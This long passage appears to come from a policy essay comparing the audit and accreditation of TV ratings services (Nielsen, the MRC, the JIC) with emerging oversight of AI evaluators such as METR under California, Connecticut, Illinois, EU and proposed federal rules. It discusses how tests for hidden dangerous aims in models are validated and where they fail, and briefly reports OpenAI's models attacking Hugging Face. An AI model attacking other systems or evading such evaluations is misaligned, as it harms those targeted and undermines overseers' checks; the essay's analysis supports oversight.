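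Either company might be able to redact as heavily as Anthropic did in November without breaking the third condition, because "intellectual property" could cover most of what was removed. The time limit would make more difference. A training method that gives a company an advantage today may be common knowledge in two years, especially if progress has doubled in speed. The evidence would still be useful then, because outsiders could check whether METR had judged it well and decide how far to trust its next assessment.

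Retaliation is the hardest of these to prevent by contract. A clause can forbid a lawsuit, but a company can still retaliate by answering emails more slowly, offering the next project to someone else or withdrawing free access to its models. An evaluator would struggle to prove that any of these was a punishment. The Forum therefore asks for funding that continues after an unwelcome result, which a pooled fund could provide.

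The Forum also points to AEF-1, a standard set of terms for evaluations that METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to adopt. A common standard helps evaluators bargain. A developer can choose the evaluator that accepts the tightest restrictions when each negotiates alone, but if they all ask for the same terms, it has to justify a refusal to more than one of them. The Forum presents embedded evaluation as a supplement to wider access for independent researchers, who can ask questions that neither the company nor its chosen evaluators thought of.

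### Access that the developer can withdraw

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that better terms would not solve the main problem, which is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank can't remove its supervisor, who has the government's power to punish, whereas METR's staff know that Anthropic can remove them.

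SE Gyges adds that METR has about 35 employees, too few to follow what a company with thousands of staff is doing. He argues that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants, partly because it has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. He calls the comparison with bank supervisors a "malicious lie". That goes well beyond his evidence, since Amodei may have chosen a poor analogy, but the point about revocable access doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

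METR's account of its spring pilot partly supports him. METR said that its work relied on strong relationships with the companies, and that this affected the pilot's design and later decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason and was slow to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, as any careful author might. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. This was a larger concession, because comparison is the main purpose of a television rating, and customers and regulators would also like to know which AI developer is the most careful. METR stood by its conclusions, but the possibility of losing access influenced its work without any company having to withdraw it.

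The case for starting with voluntary oversight is that compulsory oversight would currently have little to enforce. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. An inspector with the legal power to demand every document might still not know what counted as a pass. Voluntary work can show which records are informative, which questions staff can answer and how much has to remain secret. METR's November assessment used evidence that, a few years earlier, no legislator would have known to request.

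Publicity also makes it harder for a company to withdraw access. In the spring, a company could leave METR's pilot without the public knowing. By the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI had named their evaluators publicly, so an abrupt end would attract attention. They can still reduce access gradually, as Apollo says OpenAI has done, and a developer under strong commercial pressure might decide to end access despite a week of bad headlines. A contract with a fixed term, a notice period and a duty to publish the reason for ending early would make both harder, and a company could sign one without waiting for a law.

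A contract would still leave the company free not to renew. When YouTube cancelled its Barb subscription, Barb kept measuring YouTube for about six months because the panel homes still had their meters. If Anthropic declined to renew METR's access, METR could keep testing Anthropic's public models but would immediately lose access to the unreleased ones. Compulsory audits, which Illinois will begin in 2028, remove the option of having no auditor.

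## How audience ratings are audited and accredited

In the 1960s, US congressional investigators caught some ratings companies inventing their data. Congress let the broadcasting industry regulate itself instead of making audits compulsory, and the body now called the Media Rating Council (MRC) has filled that role ever since. It arranges for accountants to audit ratings services and decides which services meet its standards. No service has to apply, and one that fails can still sell its ratings.

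### What the Harris hearings found

Oren Harris, an Arkansas congressman who chaired the House Commerce Committee, began by asking three statisticians whether the ratings were sound. They looked at seven services and concluded that all were doing a reasonable technical job, although advertisers misused the results. According to Buzzard's *Chains of Gold* (1990), a history of the ratings business, members of Harris's subcommittee criticized the statisticians for spending only a day at each company and accepting its account of its own methods.

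Harris held public hearings in 1963 and 1964. His investigators questioned field workers and asked the companies to produce their diaries, in which households record what they watch or listen to. Two small companies could produce very little. Videodex had given up its national sample of 9,200 homes in 1958 but sold the ABC network a national study the following year. Colon had a fictitious staff and published ratings without carrying out surveys.

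Nielsen's faults were less blatant but mattered more, because it had at least 90 per cent of the network business. Investigators obtained the names of seventy families in its secret sample from its own field workers, and a network could have done the same. In Louisville, Nielsen had thrown out radio diaries containing 26 per cent of the data credited to non-subscribing stations, but only 5 per cent of the data credited to subscribers. This could have made a non-subscriber's audience look 22 per cent smaller than a subscriber's audience of the same size. In another case, Nielsen claimed a sample of 205 diaries but could find only 123, which would make the sampling error about 29 per cent larger than clients had reason to expect. Its main rival, the American Research Bureau (ARB), claimed 160 diaries and produced all of them.

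Nielsen had also replaced only 12 per cent of its national sample of 1,200 homes since 1947. The old sample had favoured CBS, so when Nielsen renewed most of it in 1964, the three networks had their closest ratings race in television history. ABC and NBC had probably been losing advertising money for years because of which homes were in the sample.

The Federal Trade Commission obtained two orders in 1963. One required Nielsen, ARB and a third company, Pulse, to stop presenting estimates as exact measurements. Nielsen had been claiming accuracy to the nearest hundred homes, even though each home in its national sample stood for more than 40,000. The other order dealt with Nielsen's monopoly and required it to license its meter patents free of charge for four years. Neither order settled who would check the ratings from year to year.

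### An industry council instead of a law

The National Association of Broadcasters proposed that the industry check ratings itself. In 1964 the new Broadcast Rating Council, later renamed the MRC, issued its minimum standards and began surprise inspections of thirty field sites a year. Harris's committee advised against a law in its final report, published in January 1966. It thought a law would burden the government and found it "doubtful that more would be accomplished" than by effective self-regulation. George Ivie, who runs the MRC, quoted this passage at a 2005 hearing, published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 1372, The Fair Ratings Act* (2011).

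The committee was therefore endorsing a system that had been running for almost two years. Broadcasters had created it partly to head off regulation, and according to Buzzard the same threat helped persuade stations to pay for better ratings. When ARB doubled its samples and raised its prices by 50 to 60 per cent, stations cancelled in protest, but they came back because they feared government regulation and had no alternative.

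The council also had to comply with antitrust law. Its members were competitors who jointly judged their suppliers, and an agreement to buy only from suppliers that passed would have looked like a boycott. The Justice Department reviewed the procedures in July 1964 and found no violation. Members remain free to buy ratings from a service that has failed.

In its early audits, the council checked only whether a service followed the method it had disclosed, not whether the method was any good. People in the business said the council measured "honesty, not sanity". These audits would have caught Videodex, but a service that sampled only people listed in the telephone book could have passed if it disclosed that limit.

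### How a service earns accreditation

In 2005 about 95 organisations belonged to the MRC, including broadcasters, cable and internet companies, publishers, advertising agencies and advertisers. Ratings companies may not join. Each member paid $10,500 a year, whatever its size, and appointed one person to the board, usually its top media researcher. The MRC had no other income of its own, so it operated on about $1 million a year.

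A service that wants accreditation first discloses its full method. The MRC's standards govern how the service operates, from choosing the sample to calculating the ratings. They also list what it must tell its customers, such as its response rates, how it fills in missing data, and any errors it has found in published ratings.

The MRC then contracts an accounting firm to audit the service. In 2005 the firm was Ernst & Young, which kept a team that worked only on these audits. The auditors test the sample, the meters or diaries, the data processing and the work of any contractors. The service pays the bill, which PPC Land says can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars for a large operation. But the service doesn't choose the auditor, so an accounting firm that wants the work next year has to satisfy the MRC. The proposed fund for AI evaluations would separate paying from choosing in the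 same way.

The audit report, typically 150 to 300 pages long, goes to a committee of MRC members who use that kind of rating. They read it along with the rating service's reply, and they sign confidentiality agreements because the report contains trade secrets. The MRC's staff recommend a decision, the committee votes on it, and the full board makes the final decision. Members vote in writing, and the MRC doesn't reveal how each one voted.

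A member with a "vested interest" in a decision may join the discussion but not vote. The MRC must interpret this rule narrowly, because nearly all its members earn or spend money based on Nielsen's ratings, and a broader reading would leave almost nobody to vote on them.

Accreditation covers a particular product, not a whole company. It lasts only as long as the service submits to annual audits, and a significant change of method leads to a new review. The Media Rating Council (MRC) audits about 110 products, including some that belong to the companies being measured. In the first three months of 2026, it granted or renewed accreditation for Google's counts of YouTube advertising and for similar counts by Amazon and Pinterest (Media Rating Council, 2026). An audit can confirm that Google counts advertisements the way it says it does, but it doesn't give Barb or anyone else a right to count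 YouTube's viewers independently.

### What the MRC can do to a service that fails

The MRC's strongest sanction is to suspend or withdraw accreditation, which also removes the right to display the MRC's logo. It can also grant conditional accreditation while a service makes agreed fixes, or allow a hiatus, during which the service is neither audited nor accredited. A hiatus can last up to a year, according to AdExchanger.

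The MRC announces these decisions but can't publish an audit's findings unless the service and the auditor agree. In 2025 it revoked accreditation for Nielsen's radio ratings in seven small markets, including Reno. Radio Ink's *MRC Revokes Nielsen Audio Accreditation in Seven Markets* noted that the MRC gave no reason. An advertiser in Reno that didn't belong to the MRC could learn that the local ratings had lost accreditation, but not whether they were likely to be too high or too low.

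Withholding accreditation works best when customers can do without the product. In Boston, the MRC refused to accredit a new Nielsen service that used electronic people meters. Nielsen launched it anyway, but most local broadcasters didn't use it. Nielsen then fixed the faults and won accreditation in the autumn of 2002, about nine months after the first audit. But in 2004 it launched similar services in larger cities without waiting for approval.

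Senator Conrad Burns, who had once run a network of television and radio stations, responded with the bill discussed at the 2005 hearing. It would have required Nielsen to undergo MRC audits and make changes if its ratings fell below minimum standards. Burns told the Senate Commerce Committee that the MRC needed "some teeth". Ivie didn't ask for enforcement powers. He warned that the bill raised difficult antitrust and liability questions, and he opposed a blanket ban on selling unaccredited ratings. He wanted Nielsen to commit to future audits and sign a voluntary code of conduct. The bill never became law.

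Ivie's caution is understandable. If the MRC could take the only national ratings off the market, its members might never vote to do so, because they would lose the figures they trade on. But a voluntary system depends on services being willing to take part, so the MRC may hesitate to be strict with one that could leave.

### The undercount of 2021

Nielsen's field staff visit panel homes to repair meters and recruit replacements. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Nielsen could not manage these homes properly and began to undercount viewers. An undercount can happen without anyone falsifying data. If the meters in 4 per cent of homes stop recording but the homes stay in the sample, those homes are counted as having the television off, and ratings come out about 4 per cent too low.

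The VAB, the networks' trade body, complained of an undercount and pressed for action. In May 2021 the MRC confirmed the undercount. Nielsen admitted an error of 1 to 6 per cent, while PPC Land gives a range of 2 to 6 per cent for adults aged 18 to 49.

The VAB's estimate that the undercount cost its members $1.6–2.3 billion may be too high. Some of the loss was real, because a network whose measured audience falls short of its guarantee owes the advertiser free time. But the error lowered every network's ratings, and advertisers still wanted to be on television, so networks could have charged more per thousand viewers for time they had not yet sold. An estimate that multiplied the missing viewers by the usual price would leave out any such increase. Advertisers were also reaching more people than they had paid for.

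In August 2021 Nielsen asked for a hiatus for its national ratings, which would have let it repair the panel without a formal penalty. The MRC's board refused, and on 1 September it voted to suspend accreditation for both the national and the local services. The local ratings had been on hiatus since January.

The local decision was based partly on the board's assessment of whether Nielsen could properly integrate homes that receive television only over the internet, according to Digital TV News' *MRC suspends accreditation of Nielsen local TV services*. Nielsen had been leaving these broadband-only homes out of its local panels and planned to add them that October. Its chief executive, David Kenny, replied that they made up nearly 30 per cent of television households in some markets, as TV Technology's *Networks, Nielsen React to MRC Accreditation Loss* reported. Leaving out so many homes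 biased the ratings, but adding them badly could create a new bias. Adding them would probably also lower the ratings of stations that rely on aerials and cable, and some of those stations' owners sit on the MRC. Without access to the audit, outsiders can't tell how much the objection reflected commercial interests rather than statistical concerns.

Advertisers and networks kept using the ratings after the suspension. More than a year later, Next TV's *Suspension of Nielsen Accreditation Stays in Place as Nielsen One Launch Nears* described Nielsen as still the predominant currency for billions of dollars of advertising. For the reasons given earlier, no network could easily switch alone, even after the suspension.

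Nielsen added 2,500 homes to its panel between March and the suspension, according to S&P Global, and planned to enlarge the sample by 15 per cent by the second quarter of 2023. It also promised to explain changes of method to a new MRC subcommittee. Kenny later told AdExchanger that the dispute had brought "radical transparency" on both sides, but as a chief executive trying to win back accreditation, he had reason to say so. Angry customers would have pressed Nielsen to improve anyway, so it is hard to know how much difference the suspension made.

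The MRC restored Nielsen's accreditation in April 2023, after about nineteen months. AdExchanger's *Nielsen Wins Back Its Accreditation For National TV Ratings* pointed out that this covered only the company's national ratings, not its local or digital services.

### A second seal of approval

In January 2023, while Nielsen's accreditation was still suspended, US broadcasters set up the US Joint Industry Committee (JIC) through OpenAP, an advertising company owned by television networks. Media agencies also take part. The JIC certifies competing ratings services as fit for buying and selling advertising, rather than commissioning its own service as Barb does.

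The JIC certified Comscore and VideoAmp in April 2024 and gave iSpot conditional certification, as Digital TV News' *U.S. Joint Industry Committee certifies Comscore and VideoAmp* (2024) reported. All three had full certification by 2025, when the JIC checked them again. Marketing Dive describes more than 699 tests, over 100 questions about each company's data and governance, and a review of two years of records on programmes and advertisements. The examination was serious, but VideoAmp passed despite giving "more limited detail" in some answers, which made parts of its method harder to evaluate, according to MediaPost's *JIC Issues Updated Measurement Provider Analysis*.

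Nielsen refused to join, for obvious commercial reasons. It already held the market position that certification was supposed to help its rivals reach, and joining would have meant being tested by a process that some of its largest customers had designed while they looked for alternatives to Nielsen. Once the MRC restored its accreditation, Nielsen also had the approval of an older and stricter body.

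The networks also had an interest in the outcome. In the VAB's blind tests, described earlier, the rivals' ratings for cable channels were much higher than Nielsen's. Certifying those rivals gave the networks more bargaining power over Nielsen and perhaps larger audiences to sell. The JIC's tests may have been fair, but an advertiser would want to know that the sellers had helped write them.

By autumn 2026 the two bodies had approved different sets of services:

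| Company | MRC | JIC |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen | National television ratings accredited | Not certified |
| Comscore | National and local television ratings accredited | Certified |
| VideoAmp | Withdrew before completing the audit | Certified |
| iSpot | Accredited only for data on which advertisements ran | Certified |

The MRC and the JIC deny that they compete. Thomas (2026) reports in *VideoAmp Withdrawn from Accreditation, MRC Confirms* that both agree the JIC works faster and less rigorously. The JIC checks whether a service is ready for trading, while the MRC audits the method in depth. This could be a useful division of labour if services went on to the MRC audit after passing the JIC's check.

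VideoAmp finished the preliminary stage of Media Rating Council (MRC) accreditation in July 2024 but had withdrawn by June 2026, and it will reconsider in 2027. In September 2026 the U.S. Joint Industry Committee (JIC) certified it for another two years, along with Comscore and iSpot, according to MediaPost's *U.S. JIC Recertifies Comscore, iSpot, VideoAmp For 'Transactability'* (2026). VideoAmp may have had good reasons to postpone an expensive audit. Even so, a company has less reason to pay for MRC accreditation if it can do business with the JIC's certification, which is easier to get. Banks before 2008 could similarly take their mortgage bonds to a more generous rating agency.

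Some people in the business distrust the JIC's newer seal. In comments on MediaPost's *VideoAmp, Nielsen One Pull Out Of MRC Accreditation Process*, the consultant Tony Jarvis wrote that OpenAP has a serious conflict of interest and "masquerades as a JIC". Ed Papazian of Media Dynamics objected that each seller could choose whichever currency favoured it. These are only two opinions, and nobody seems to have measured advertisers' trust before and after 2023. But Nielsen still dominates the national market, so not many customers have left it yet because of the JIC's seal.

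### Nielsen under review again

In January 2025, the MRC accredited Nielsen's current national service, which adds data from televisions and set-top boxes to the panel. Within months, the MRC noticed odd results. According to its *MRC Releases Update on the MRC-Accredited Nielsen National Big Data + Panel* (2026), the measured audience aged 25 to 54, averaged over the whole day, was more than 10 per cent smaller in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier. This gives some support to the VAB's complaint about that age group, which Nielsen had dismissed. Part of the drop may have been real, since viewing habits also change.

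In September 2025 the MRC told Nielsen that it had to make four improvements to keep its accreditation:

- Use an independent source to estimate how many homes have each kind of television equipment.
- Make better estimates of who is watching in homes where it has data only from the device.
- Simplify the way it weights the panel, and reduce the random error in the ratings.
- Recruit more people from groups the panel under-represents, such as Hispanic households that mainly speak Spanish.

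By March 2026 Nielsen had adopted an independent study of television equipment, which the MRC had audited and accredited separately, and had made progress on recruitment. Nielsen planned to make the other two changes in April, and the MRC was still waiting for full estimates of their effect on ratings. The MRC said it regretted the disruption to the market, and it kept Nielsen's accreditation under evaluation.

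These demands went well beyond the old test of honesty. The MRC wanted Nielsen to use a better method, and wasn't accusing it of departing from its stated one. The MRC got part of what it wanted, even though its members don't elect Nielsen's board. Its influence over Nielsen also creates a conflict of interest, because every change raises some members' ratings and lowers others', and those members help decide which changes Nielsen has to make.

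Nielsen put its radio diary service on a six-month hiatus in June 2026, according to the Media Rating Council (MRC, 2026). In October the MRC revoked or denied accreditation for Nielsen's radio ratings in nearly two dozen markets where the company uses portable people meters, devices that panellists carry with them. MediaPost's *MRC Revokes, Denies Nearly Two Dozen Nielsen PPM Markets* (2026) noted that Nielsen also uses these meters to estimate how many people watch television together. Because the MRC accredits each product separately, a buyer who sees its logo on the national television ratings might not realise that they rely partly on a meter whose radio ratings lost or were denied accreditation in many markets.

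### Whether the MRC is worth keeping

The events of 2021 could support an argument for abolishing the MRC. Nielsen's national ratings were accredited and audited every year, yet the undercount became public only after the networks complained. Customers kept using the ratings after the MRC suspended accreditation. If accreditation neither prevents a large error nor affects sales afterwards, it may mainly give buyers a false sense of security.

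Accreditation may also protect Nielsen from competition. An audit costing $500,000 would be 0.02 per cent of the $2.5 billion that Nielsen earned from measurement in 2021, but 1 per cent of the revenue of a rival earning $50 million. A small company that keeps improving its method pays again each time a significant change requires a new audit. The MRC can also be slow. According to PPC Land, companies sold keyword filters as "brand safety" for about seven years after a 2018 industry standard called for analysis of the content itself. The MRC did not restrict the term until October 2025.

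But without the MRC, outsiders would know much less about how Nielsen produces its ratings. Nielsen would be unlikely to open its records to each customer separately, and few customers could afford to audit it alone. *MRC-accreditaties* explains that CIM, the Belgian measurement body, values its MRC membership partly for what it learns from the confidential reports. The MRC also confirmed the VAB's 2021 accusation, which gave advertisers reason to take it seriously even though they had been benefiting from the error. A rival ratings company could not have confirmed it, because its higher figures would not prove that Nielsen's were wrong.

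Keeping the MRC and reducing its secrecy would make more sense than replacing it with the JIC, which does less auditing and has closer ties to the sellers. The MRC now publishes accreditation letters for the services that pass. For those that fail, it could also publish the main reason and the likely direction of the error without revealing trade secrets. Basing audit fees on a service's revenue would make them easier for challengers to afford.

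Buyers could also strengthen the sanction themselves. PPC Land reports that advertising contracts often make billing conditional on accreditation. A contract for television time could require the parties to settle their accounts using another accredited service if Nielsen loses its accreditation. Such a clause would have been hard to write in 2021, but Comscore's national ratings have been accredited since March 2024.

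## How AI evaluators are licensed and overseen

AI has no equivalent of the MRC. Anyone can call themselves an AI evaluator, and Kalkar and colleagues point out that there are no criteria or institutions yet for certifying one. American states began to fill this gap in 2026. California and Connecticut will approve evaluators but won't require developers to use them, while Illinois will require large developers to hire auditors, who won't need approval from any public body.

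### What an accreditor can check

An accreditor can examine the competence of an evaluator's staff, the evaluator's conduct, and the validity of its methods. Competence is fairly easy to test. In forensic science, an outside body gives laboratories cases whose answers it already knows and counts how many they get right. Kalkar and colleagues propose testing AI evaluators the same way, with the test cases hidden among ordinary work where possible so that nobody can make a special effort on them.

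An accreditor can use an evaluator's records to check its conduct. It can compare the evaluator's report with the original plan, look for undisclosed conflicts of interest, and check that nobody left out an awkward finding. The MRC's early audits were mostly of this kind.

Validity is harder to check, because competent and honest people can correctly carry out a test that doesn't measure what it is meant to. Other fields check a method by comparing its results with known ones. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, calls for comparing computer models of reactor accidents with experimental data. To check a test that looks for hidden dangerous aims in AI models in the same way, an accreditor would need models already known to have such aims.

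Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous tendency before anyone tests it. A test finds the tendency with probability *s* when it is there, and raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when it isn't. After a clean result, the chance that the model has the tendency is

0.1(1 − *s*) / [0.1(1 − *s*) + 0.9 × 0.95]

If *s* is 90 per cent, the remaining chance is about 1 per cent. If *s* is 20 per cent, it is nearly 9 per cent, barely lower than before the test. An accreditor who checked only competence and conduct would see no difference between the two tests.

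Researchers can estimate *s* by planting the tendency in some models and counting how often the test finds it. If the test found it in nine models out of ten, the 95 per cent confidence interval for *s* would still run from about 55 per cent to nearly 100. At 55 per cent, a clean result leaves a 5 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. A planted tendency may also be easier to find than one that training produced by accident. Tests of hacking ability are easier to validate, because evaluators can check whether models that do well on them also break into realistic networks.

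### What the ISO standards cover

California's and Connecticut's laws refer evaluators to existing standards, including those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO publishes many of its standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

ISO/IEC 17025 applies to many kinds of testing laboratories, including those that test drinking water or concrete. A laboratory must show that it is impartial, its staff are competent and its equipment works. If it develops its own method, it must validate the method for the intended use and evaluate the uncertainty of its results. It must also compare its performance with that of other laboratories where it can.

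In principle, these requirements cover validity as well as competence and conduct. But the standard contains no test methods, and the amount of validation it requires depends on the use. A water laboratory can buy a reference sample containing a certified amount of lead, but an AI laboratory can't buy an equivalent, such as a model with a certified tendency to deceive. An AI laboratory might therefore satisfy an assessor with a well-documented validation study that told its customers little about *s*.

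ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, instead sets requirements for firms that certify companies' AI management systems, meaning their policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling AI risks. The certifiers must be impartial and use auditors who understand AI, but they don't have to test any models. A company can earn a certificate for managing risks in an orderly way even if its latest model has a dangerous ability that nobody has looked for. Neither standard sets an acceptable level of risk.

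### Approved evaluators that nobody has to use

California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). It sets no date for the first designation, although The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported the 2028 date as the deadline for certifying the organisations themselves.

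Applicants will have to submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and the agency will consider how they manage conflicts of interest. The agency will also write procedures for suspending IVOs for problems such as misleading claims, poor records or lapses in cybersecurity. It must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so AI companies will help shape the criteria for the organizations that evaluate them.

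An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses, at "reasonable market rates", provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency will have to decide how to treat non-cash support. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, METR's investigation used about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI, according to The Next Web.

SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed amendments on 24 August that made this clear. The amendments also removed a proposed state commission and the requirement that the state write minimum safety standards, so California will decide who is qualified to judge AI systems but won't set a minimum level of safety for them.

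Developers may still volunteer for an audit because it could help them in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

A companion law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. A covered audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an ordinary benchmark test would probably not count.

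To register, an auditor provides a short description of itself, its audit procedures, and the basis for any claim that they are accurate or valid. The agency publishes this information, but the law doesn't require it to judge whether the claims are true. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the registry.

The rules on conduct are stricter. Auditors can't review systems they helped to build, or assign anyone who worked for the audited company on the matter under review in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from joining that company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in the audit. Licensed accountants can instead follow their own profession's rules on independence.

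Connecticut will run a pilot from October 2027 to 31 March 2031. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Participation is voluntary for developers, and those that take part can choose among the approved IVOs.

Fathom, a nonprofit, campaigns for laws on independent verification organizations (IVOs). In a Fathom announcement, Johns Hopkins professor Gillian Hadfield said that "government sets the safety outcomes" and licensed experts verify whether companies achieve them. The Connecticut law leaves more to the experts. Each applicant proposes which risks it will cover, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it, and the department decides whether to approve the application. Two approved IVOs could therefore set different limits for the same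 risk, and a developer could choose the less strict one.

Connecticut has an unusual check on validity. The department's commissioner can withdraw an IVO's approval if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the IVO claimed to guard against, and the harm reveals a serious fault in the IVO's methods. This check comes too late for the people harmed, and it can't do much about disasters too rare to happen during a three-and-a-half-year pilot. For common harms, though, the commissioner could judge an IVO by its results as well as its paperwork.

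### A compulsory audit without a licence

Illinois is the only state to require an independent audit of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

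The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience working with people who understand frontier model safety, but no public body has to confirm this before the audit begins.

Illinois gives auditors a legal right, which voluntary evaluators lack, to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can make auditors read this material on its premises and restrict note-taking. The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days, but it can redact trade secrets and sensitive security information. The state's emergency agency and attorney general are also entitled only to a redacted copy, so they may struggle to tell whether the auditor did a good job.

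The audit covers the developer's compliance with the part of the law on safety frameworks. Each developer must write a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish it and follow it. But the developer defines the thresholds for deciding when a model's abilities could be dangerous. An auditor must report any serious breach of the developer's own rules, but doesn't have to give an opinion on whether those rules were strict enough.

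### Europe's two kinds of outside evaluator

The European Union doesn't license evaluators of general-purpose AI models, but the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to establish whether it complies with the law, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers since August 2026.

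Developers arrange the routine testing themselves. The Act requires them to evaluate models that pose systemic risks, and presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds testing by independent external evaluators, whom the developer chooses. Signatories can skip the external testing if a model is similar to one already judged safe enough, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers that want to avoid outside testing little reason to help the field grow.

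| Rule | Who approves evaluators | Who must undergo evaluation | Who chooses the evaluator | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | Nobody | Whoever wants an assessment | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody; the same agency keeps a registry | Nobody under this law | Whoever commissions the audit | January 2029 |
| Connecticut pilot | Department of Consumer Protection | Nobody | The developer | October 2027 to March 2031 |
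| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody | Large frontier developers, every year | The developer | January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | European Commission | Developers the Commission investigates | European Commission | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Nobody | Signatories whose models pose systemic risks, with exceptions | The developer | Published July 2025 |

### The federal proposals

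Two proposals in the US Congress would license evaluators and require developers to use them. In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026) describes as the first comprehensive federal framework for AI proposed in Congress. Frontier developers would have to obtain audits twice a year from evaluators called IVOs, which would be licensed by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The draft would also override some state AI laws for three years, which could affect the new audit rules.

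The FRONTIER Act followed in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. A summary by BillTrack50 describes yearly audits for large developers and continuing assessments by licensed IVOs for very large ones. Kalkar and colleagues write that these assessments would take place every six months and that the Department of Commerce would license the IVOs. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a developer would count as very large if it had $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

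Both proposals concentrate power in the Department of Commerce. Under the June draft, CAISI, which is part of the department, would both test models and license other testers. Under the FRONTIER Act, CAISI would develop evaluation standards and the department would issue the licences. Either way, a department whose job includes promoting American business would decide who may evaluate America's largest AI companies. An IVO might therefore hesitate to embarrass a company the government favoured.

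The June draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Some protection makes sense, because a developer could ruin a small evaluator by suing it. But broad immunity would also protect an evaluator whose carelessness contributed to an injury. It would reduce *L*, the loss an evaluator suffers when somebody exposes its leniency, and so make leniency more profitable. Immunity from only the developer's lawsuits would protect honest evaluators with fewer of these drawbacks.

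The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that some in the industry object to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime". The penalties are not especially aggressive. A violation would cost $1 million, or 0.02 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $5 billion.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it would let the government act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control over a model, with the potential to kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Government action would then depend on some of the findings that evaluators are least able to validate. A regulator could be fairly sure that a company's precautions were poor but have no test showing that the danger was imminent.

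### Keeping the roles apart

Kalkar and colleagues propose a system in which no one applies rules they made or judges the quality of their own work. Their example is an AI tutor for schools that an education company built on a frontier developer's model.

Legislators would decide which uses of AI are risky enough to need an IVO. A standards body would set minimum requirements for evaluations, and research institutions would study whether the methods work. A designation body would approve IVOs for particular kinds of work, so approval to assess classroom tutors would not automatically allow an IVO to assess cyberattacks. The administrator of the pooled fund would choose and pay the IVO that assesses the tutor.

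Before testing, the IVO would record its question, the version of the tutor, the methods and the evidence it needed. Some of that evidence would come from the frontier developer. If the developer refused to supply it, an arbitration authority would make a binding decision on whether it had to. If the evidence was still missing, the IVO could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't pass by withholding documents.

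Kalkar and colleagues cite a case in Michigan, where the state's auditor general asked for data on an algorithm used by the unemployment agency. The agency depended on an outside contractor for the data and couldn't provide them completely or on time, which hampered the audits. A school that buys an AI tutor would be in the same position unless the law obliged the frontier developer to cooperate.

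The education company could respond to the findings, fix the problems and have the IVO test the tutor again. If it disputed a finding on technical grounds, a panel of other IVOs would give an opinion, and any unresolved disagreement would stay on the record. Regulators, courts and buyers, not the IVO, would decide whether schools could use the tutor, using the IVO's report as evidence.

The designation body would also review the IVOs' work, including evaluations chosen at random, those with high stakes and those that had drawn credible complaints. An IVO that had reached an unsupported conclusion would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. An IVO with serious or repeated failures would receive no new work and could lose its designation. The designation body would never evaluate an AI system, and CAISI would break this rule under the June draft.

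The separation is weakest in appeals. The fund administrator would choose both the original IVO and the panel that reviews a disputed finding, so a reversal could reflect badly on the administrator's first choice. Drawing the panel by lot from qualified IVOs would reduce this problem.

Speed is a bigger difficulty, because Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to reassess a system when its model changes, and they note that leading developers release a new model about every two months. If approving the test plan took two weeks, testing four, the company's response two and retesting two, the final report would arrive after ten weeks and might describe a model the developer had already replaced. Most of the proposed institutions also don't exist yet or have no mandate to do this work.

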